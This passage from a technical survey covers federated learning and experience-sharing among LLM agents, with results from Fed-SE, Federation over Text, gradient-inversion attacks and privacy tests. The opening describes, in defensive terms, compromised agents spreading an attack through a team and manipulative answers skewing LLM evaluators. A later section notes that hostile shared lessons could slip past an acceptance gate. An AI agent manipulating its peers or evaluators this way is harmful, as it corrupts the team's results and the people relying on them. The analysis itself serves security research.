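The guarantees of robust aggregation assume that the number of hostile participants stays below a fixed limit. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the share of compromised agents can grow during a task as an attack spreads from one agent to another, which weakens those guarantees. A team that starts with one hostile agent out of seven may no longer have an honest majority by the end.

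Evaluators are exposed in the same way. In DecentLLMs, every evaluator reads every worker's answer, so one manipulative answer could distort most of the scores, and the geometric median would then follow the distorted majority. Jo and Park didn't test this, but they did use different models as evaluators, which may help if the models don't all respond to the same manipulation.

Limiting what agents can send is a stronger protection. If an agent may report only a number from 0 to 10, an ordinary program can reject anything else and compute the median itself. The agent can still lie about the number, but it can't give the recipient instructions. The limit also prevents the allergy agent from explaining why it reported 0.

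### Hiding contributions makes them harder to check

Robust aggregation also conflicts with secure aggregation, which protects privacy by showing the server only the sum of the clients' updates. To resist hostile clients with a median or Krum, the server has to compare individual updates. *FORTA* (2025) describes this conflict as a fundamental challenge.

Some protocols compromise by letting the server learn the distances between updates but not the updates themselves. Krum needs only these distances, but they also reveal something about the clients, as *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) acknowledges. Proving that a masked vote is a 0 or a 1 doesn't solve the problem either, because a valid vote may still be dishonest. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (September 2026) still described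 it as unclear whether robust rules are compatible with existing secure aggregation methods.

The conflict is harder to resolve for text because the distance between two messages doesn't show which is true. To check the allergy warning, someone has to look at the patient's record, and isolation restricts who can do that.

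## Federation over Text and Fed-SE: sharing lessons instead of records

Federated learning began as a way for clients to learn from one another's experience. The agents described so far mostly exchange information to finish a single task, but agents can also learn from one another between tasks. For example, a hospital's agent that has found a way around a faulty booking system could share the workaround with another hospital's agent without mentioning any patient.

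Fed-SE and Federation over Text show the main ways to share lessons while keeping trajectories with the client. Fed-SE has clients upload model updates, as in ordinary federated learning, while Federation over Text has them upload lessons written in plain language. The written lessons are far smaller than model updates and work across different models, but nobody has shown how to put a firm limit on what they reveal.

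### What agents can share

Yang and colleagues reviewed research up to the end of September 2026 and sorted it by the part of the agent that improves. A dash in the table means they give no size.

| Part of the agent | What a client uploads | What the upload can reveal | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Add-on weights, gradients or prompts | Training text, if someone inverts the weights; examples quoted in a prompt | About 76 MB per round for add-on weights |
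| Memory | Insights, reasoning strategies, workflows | Private content quoted in the text | – |
| Tools | Descriptions of tools, counts of calls and successes | The design of internal systems, details of calls | 0.08 to 20 MB |
| Rewards | Parameters of an evaluator, or scores | Outcomes of individual cases | – |
| Structured knowledge and skills | Rules, changes ("patches") to a library of skills | Business processes | 0.1 to 0.3 MB for skill patches |

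Their running example is a group of banks whose agents verify customers' identities. One bank's agent might learn to standardise the spelling of foreign names before searching a company register. Another might learn that three wrong one-time codes lock an account for 30 minutes. Neither lesson contains customer data, but the second would be useful to a fraudster.

Yang and colleagues found that none of the five methods that share text or rules uses a formal privacy mechanism such as differential privacy. Only two of the five, Federation over Text and FederatedSkill, test what their uploads reveal.

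### Fed-SE: training on successes

*Fed-SE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies federated averaging to adapters, which are small sets of add-on weights. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, W. An adapter leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers.

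A round has five steps:

1. The server sends every client the current adapter.
2. Each client's agent attempts tasks in its own environment. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.
3. The client discards the failures and stores the successful trajectories with those from earlier rounds.
4. It trains the adapter to make the actions in the stored trajectories more probable.
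5. It uploads the adapter. The server takes the plain mean of all the adapters, and every client starts the next round from that mean.

There is a mathematical reason to discard the failures. Let R be the reward for a trajectory τ, π(τ) the probability that the agent in training would produce it, and π_old(τ) the probability for the agent that did produce it. Because x ≥ 1 + log x for every positive x,

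expected reward = E[R · π(τ) / π_old(τ)] ≥ E[R · log π(τ)] + constant

where E is the average over the collected trajectories. Failures have R = 0, so they contribute nothing to the average on the right. Making the successes more probable therefore raises a lower limit on the expected reward.

Chen and colleagues tested Fed-SE with Llama-2-7B, a small, old model, for 20 rounds in five environments. The agents followed instructions in a grid world (BabyAI), shopped on a simulated website (WebShop), crafted objects from a recipe list (TextCraft), navigated a maze, and played the word game Wordle. All three baselines learned only from a fixed set of recorded demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent.

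| Method | BabyAI | WebShop | TextCraft | Maze | Wordle | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 64 | 68 | 34 | 20 | 8 | 53 |
| All demonstrations in one place | 62 | 59 | 36 | 36 | 0 | 49 |
| Federated averaging | 70 | 61 | 49 | 28 | 16 | 56 |
| Fed-SE | 92 | 66 | 52 | 80 | 16 | 66 |

Chen and colleagues report a relative improvement of about 18% over federated averaging, which is a difference of ten percentage points. Their reported averages also differ from the plain means of the five columns, which are 45% for federated averaging and 61% for Fed-SE. Nearly two thirds of the larger gap between the plain means comes from the maze.

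It is unclear how much of Fed-SE's gain comes from sharing, because its agents practised and the baseline agents didn't. Practice alone might explain most of the gain. The paper doesn't test a client that practises alone and never merges its adapter with others. Among the methods without practice, federated averaging scored only three points higher than clients on their own. The WebShop client scored 68% alone, slightly higher than in Fed-SE, so it may not have benefited from joining.

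In further tests, keeping failed attempts in the training data lowered average success from 66.1% to 40.5%, and success at Wordle dropped to zero after round 8. Leaving out the trajectories from earlier rounds lowered success in the maze from 80% to 40%. Weighting clients by their number of successes, much as ordinary federated averaging weights them by number of records, lowered average success to 59.8%. Clients with easy tasks collect many successes, and their adapters then dominate the mean.

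At rank 8, each upload is 76.3 MB, which adds up to about 1.5 GB per client over 20 rounds. Rank 16 doubled the upload size and added only 1.6 points in a separate comparison.

### Reconstructing trajectories from gradients

Fed-SE protects data only by keeping it local. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they use neither differential privacy nor encryption, and that an attacker might reconstruct training data from the updates. They didn't test any attacks.

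*Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (Bhujel, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an agent's gradients can reveal. The agents attacked are simulated robots that navigate through rooms using a camera, not language models. After each step, the robot computes a gradient and sends it to an honest-but-curious server, which tries to recover what the robot saw and did.

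The actions are the easiest part to recover. The last layer of the robot's network has a set of weights for each possible action. For each action k, the server adds up the corresponding entries in the gradient and gets

sₖ = c · (pₖ − 1) if the robot took action k, and c · pₖ otherwise

where pₖ is the probability that the network gave to action k, and c is the same for every action. Suppose the three possible actions had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the robot took the second, and c is 1. The sums are 0.5, −0.7 and 0.2, so the second action stands out by its sign and size. If the action turned out worse than expected, c is negative and all the signs flip, but the second action still stands out. The method is exact as long as the robot's training doesn't reward random behaviour too strongly.

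Bhujel and colleagues trained a neural network to recover the images, using gradients from other trajectories in the same kind of task. The network processes the gradients in order and uses the images it has already reconstructed to reconstruct the next one, since a robot that moves 25 centimetres sees nearly the same room. The typical error in a pixel was about 23% of the full brightness range with one gradient and about 12% with eight consecutive gradients. The attack identified every action in the main test and took less than five milliseconds per image.

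Sending only the largest 10% of the gradient's entries barely helped, as the attack still identified 99.9% of the robots' actions with one training method and 89% with another. Differentially private training reduced this to between 18% and 27%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five actions. This worked even at ε = 10, a weak formal guarantee. However, the researchers had trained the attack only on gradients without noise, so an attack trained on noisy gradients might do better. They also didn't check how well the robots could still navigate.

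Fed-SE is a harder target for this attack because each client uploads one adapter after training on a whole store of trajectories, which mixes the steps together. The robots sent a separate gradient for every step. Bhujel and colleagues say such mixing may remove some of the order their attack relies on. But the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues recovered exact sentences from averaged gradients, so mixing alone is not a reliable defence.

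Fed-SE could at least use secure aggregation, because its server needs only the sum of the adapters. Differential privacy would probably reduce accuracy too much with only five clients.

### Federation over Text: a library of insights

Yao, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Federation over Text*, replace the shared model with a shared document. Each client works on its own tasks, and a round goes as follows:

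1. The server sends every agent the current library of insights, which is empty at the start.
2. The agent attempts its task, using any insights that seem relevant.
3. It reviews its work and writes a "reasoning trace", a short account of the techniques it used, when to apply them, and how. The task and the full trajectory stay with the client.
4. The agent uploads the trace.
5. A language model on the server groups traces and existing insights that involve similar skills, looks for connections between them, and writes a new library. One trace can contribute to several insights.

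In one task, an agent had to find five upcoming technology conferences. Working alone, it kept returning to the same web pages, ran out of time after 79 tool calls and scored 0. The library later contained the insight that when searches keep failing, an agent should stop repeating them and go straight to official websites. Another insight was to lay out the report before collecting facts. With the library, the agent needed 39 calls and scored 0.98 out of 1.

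In Federation over Text, the agents get no information about whether they succeeded. Training on failures ruined the results in Fed-SE, but a library built mostly from failures still helped in Federation over Text. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the agents answered 2.5% correctly without the library, so nearly all their traces came from wrong answers. With the library, they answered 9.9% correctly. An adapter learns to imitate whatever is in its training data, whereas the model on the server can compare several traces and correct a bad one. For instance, one agent recommended choosing emails by their file names, and the server's model added that an agent must also read the emails themselves.

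Yao and colleagues built one library from 23 office tasks in PinchBench and another from 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They tested each library on tasks that hadn't contributed to it. The table gives scores in per cent. "Own insights" means the system condensed each agent's traces separately, and "pooled traces" means agents received all agents' traces uncondensed.

| Test | No library | Own insights | Pooled traces | Federation over Text |
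|---|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench, original tasks | 84.1 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 94.2 |
| PinchBench, new tasks | 84.7 | 77.4 | 76.9 | 92.2 |
| ClawEval (office tasks), new | 56.5 | 73.7 | 69.6 | 74.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, original | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics), new | 43.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 56.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science), new | 53.5 | 57.7 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming), new | 32.3 | 34.8 | 35.5 | 43.3 |

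The average gain over agents with no library is 11.9 points. The "own insights" column separates the benefit of reflection from that of sharing, a comparison Fed-SE lacks. By this measure, sharing accounts for about 8.5 of the 11.9 points, but the proportion varies a lot. On ClawEval, sharing added only one point to what agents gained from their own insights.

Sharing experience poorly can make agents perform worse than sharing nothing. On the new PinchBench tasks, agents with pooled traces did worse than agents with no library, as did agents using two other systems for sharing experience, CORAL (74.5%) and FederatedSkill (76.1%). Condensing what is shared matters, but the exact method may matter less for academic questions, where a general-purpose tool for shortening text came within two to three and a half points of Federation over Text.

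The office results come from few tasks. On the original 23, the gain was between two and three more successes. The tests also used small, cheap models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash for office work and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite for the academic questions. Stronger models may already have learned most of what such a library contains.

One advantage over adapters is that clients don't have to run the same model. DeepSeek's score on the new PinchBench tasks rose from 84.7% to 87.4% with a library that the weaker Gemini model had built, but fell to 69.4% with Gemini's pooled traces. The uploads are also small. All 23 traces in a round totaled about 28,000 tokens (roughly a tenth of a megabyte), and the returned library was about 2,000 tokens.

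### What the traces give away

Yao and colleagues tested privacy in two ways. In the first, a language model acting as the attacker read a reasoning trace and tried to reconstruct the agent's input, including the user's request and any documents. One part of the attack guessed the type of prompt, another wrote a reconstruction, and the two exchanged results for three rounds.

The researchers scored the reconstructions by token F1, which is 100% if a reconstruction has exactly the same words as the original and 0% if they share none. They also counted the pieces of personal information that the attacker recovered from the 23 PinchBench tasks.

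| What the attacker read | Token F1 | Personal details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | 67.8% | 26 |
| ExpeL | 59.3% | 8 |
| CORAL | 56.8% | 0 |
| FederatedSkill | 20.3% | 11 |
| Federation over Text | 16.4% | 0 |

ExpeL is another method that learns from agents' past attempts. Traces from Federation over Text revealed much less than full transcripts. At most, the attacker inferred file names such as "ai blog.txt", which suggest what the task was about.

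However, the FederatedSkill row shows that a low F1 score doesn't guarantee privacy. Its uploads shared almost as little wording with the originals as Federation over Text's did, yet they revealed 11 personal details. A name or an account number is only a few words long, so it hardly affects a score that covers the whole prompt. Federation over Text revealed no personal details, but it was tested on only 23 tasks. If each task is an independent trial, zero leaks is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 12%.

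The other test counted four-word sequences that appeared in both the uploads and the original tasks. The measure is the Jaccard similarity,

J = sequences in both texts / sequences in either text

which was 0.006 for traces from office tasks and 0.010 for those from Humanity's Last Exam. For the finished libraries it was 0.000. This is good evidence that agents didn't copy out long passages, but it can miss private facts in two ways.

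The first is paraphrase. Suppose a record contains "the patient stopped taking warfarin before her operation" and a trace contains "she came off blood thinners ahead of surgery". The two sentences share no four-word sequence, so J is 0, but the trace reveals the same fact. This is a serious gap because most of the leaks that the AgentLeak researchers classified were paraphrases.

The measure can also miss a sentence copied word for word. Yao and colleagues combined all the tasks into one text and all the traces into another before comparing them. A 20-word sentence contains 17 four-word sequences. If the two texts contain 100,000 different sequences in total, copying that sentence alone gives J = 0.00017, which rounds to 0.000.

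Privacy also conflicts with usefulness. When agents review their work, they are prompted for "concrete solutions rather than general principles". Concrete advice helps other agents more but is more likely to include details of the case. For example, a trace about adjusting a drug dose for a patient with one kidney could identify the patient, even without a name.

Yao and colleagues say that their tests don't establish a general privacy guarantee. They suggest that clients could write traces with a differentially private method such as DP-Fusion, but they didn't try it, and existing methods for generating private text protect long texts poorly at strict settings. An employee can read a trace before it leaves the company, a practical safeguard that isn't possible with an adapter's 20 million numbers.

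### When a client should share a lesson

Yang and colleagues propose a minimum-support rule to keep clients from sharing lessons based on only a few cases. A client shares a lesson only if at least a set number of its own records show the same pattern, and it removes identifying details before sharing. With a threshold of 20, a clinic could share a lesson about booking scans that appeared in 300 cases, but would not share one about a rare disease that appeared in three.

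In PFedMA, the server reads every proposed privacy rule before it checks for support. Here, an unsupported lesson never leaves the client.

The rule reduces the risk to individuals without giving a formal guarantee. Twenty records may all come from one patient who visits often, so counting patients would be safer. Even then, someone who already knew of 19 patients with a pattern could infer that a twentieth exists when the lesson appears. Differential privacy would add noise to the threshold so that one patient made little difference. The rule also doesn't protect the organisation. A bank's method of detecting fraud may draw on thousands of cases and still be a trade secret, as Yang and colleagues note. Finally, the rule holds back lessons about rare cases, which other clients are least likely to have learned for themselves.

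### When a client should accept one

Lessons from elsewhere can make an agent worse, as the pooled traces did. Yang and colleagues therefore propose a gate through which each client passes incoming lessons. The client tries them one at a time on test tasks of its own, and keeps a lesson only if the agent's average score rises by at least 2e, where

e = √( ((m + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/η)) / (2n) )

Here m is the number of candidate lessons, n is the number of test tasks, and η is the accepted risk that the client ends up worse off than it would be alone. The margin e allows for chance error from testing on a limited number of tasks. It grows with m because the guarantee has to hold for whichever combination of lessons the client keeps, and m lessons allow 2^m combinations, or 32 for five lessons.

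With five lessons, 200 test tasks and 95% confidence (η = 0.05),

e = √( (6 · 0.693 + 2.996) / 400 ) ≈ 0.134

so each lesson must raise the estimated success rate by about 27 percentage points. Hardly any single lesson could do that. To accept lessons that each add five points, the client would need about 5,700 test tasks, which may be more than it has.

Testing a whole library as one item is more practical. With m = 1 and 200 tasks, the required gain is about 21 points. A library that improved results by 11.9 points, the average for Federation over Text, would need about 620 tasks to pass. But the client would have to accept or reject the library as a whole, and accepting it would include any insight that harmed the client's work.

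The formula is based on very cautious assumptions, so a client that accepted more risk could use a lower threshold. The gate measures only the average score on test tasks, so a hostile lesson that helps with ordinary tasks but does harm in one rare situation could pass.

### A draft standard for training on agents' records

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Architecture for Multi-Tenant Agent Systems* (Kale, 2026) proposes a way to apply the standard protections of federated learning to agents' adapters and other numerical updates. It describes how companies that use the same agent service could train a shared model on their agents' trajectories. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working paper of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Version 02, dated 2 July 2026, is an individual submission for information only, not a standard, and expires in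 early January 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

The draft became much more cautious between versions. In January 2026, Kale assumed all participants were honest, left secure aggregation optional, and claimed the design would provide formal privacy guarantees. In the July version, Kale writes that federated learning "is not a privacy guarantee by itself" and recommends secure aggregation between organisations. Each project must state whom its differential privacy protects (a record, a user or a whole company), keep a running total of the privacy loss, and stop or seek new approval when the privacy budget runs out.

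Each project must also set a minimum number of participants per round, and the coordinator has to cancel or postpone any round that falls short. This may not be enough if the coordinator is dishonest. With a minimum of ten, it could choose one real company and nine participants that it controls, then subtract the nine known updates from the sum to recover the tenth without breaking any encryption. The draft suggests choosing participants by a random process that they can check, and having each participant add some noise.

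Some of the advice applies directly to Fed-SE. Fed-SE averages adapters element by element, but an adapter's effect is the product of two matrices, B and A, and the product of their averages generally differs from the average of their products. For example, if B and A were single numbers, both 1 for one client and both 3 for another, the clients' effects would be 1 and 9, which average 5. Averaging B and A separately gives 2 × 2 = 4. Noise in both matrices makes the error worse. One remedy is to keep either B or A fixed and train only the other.

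Kale also notes that when a company leaves and wants its data removed, deleting its records and updates doesn't remove their influence on the model. The only complete remedy is to retrain from a version that predates the company's first contribution. A text library might be easier to rebuild if the server had kept a record of which traces went into each insight, but every client that had downloaded the old library could still have a copy.

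### Clients that form a workflow

Federated learning usually treats clients as separate participants that do the same kind of work. *Weaving in the Clouds*, a paper from ICML 2026, instead treats them as stages in a workflow, where each client's work depends on the previous client's. In the opening mortgage example, each of the three agents might belong to a different company.

The system, FedWave, trains adapters by federated learning and adds a component that represents how the stages depend on one another. For each new case, a router on the server sets how the clients' expert models are combined. A further round of training uses these routing choices as a guide to which joint answers are better. The paper reports that FedWave consistently outperformed strong federated baselines and was competitive with teams that pool their data.

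This design combines learning between tasks with cooperation during them, and the two raise different privacy problems. During training, clients can keep their records and send only adapters. But a router that chooses experts to suit a case needs the case itself or some representation of it. If the router combines the clients' separate adapters, the server also has to hold each adapter individually, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. When one company passes its result to the next, averaging can't hide the result because it concerns a single applicant.
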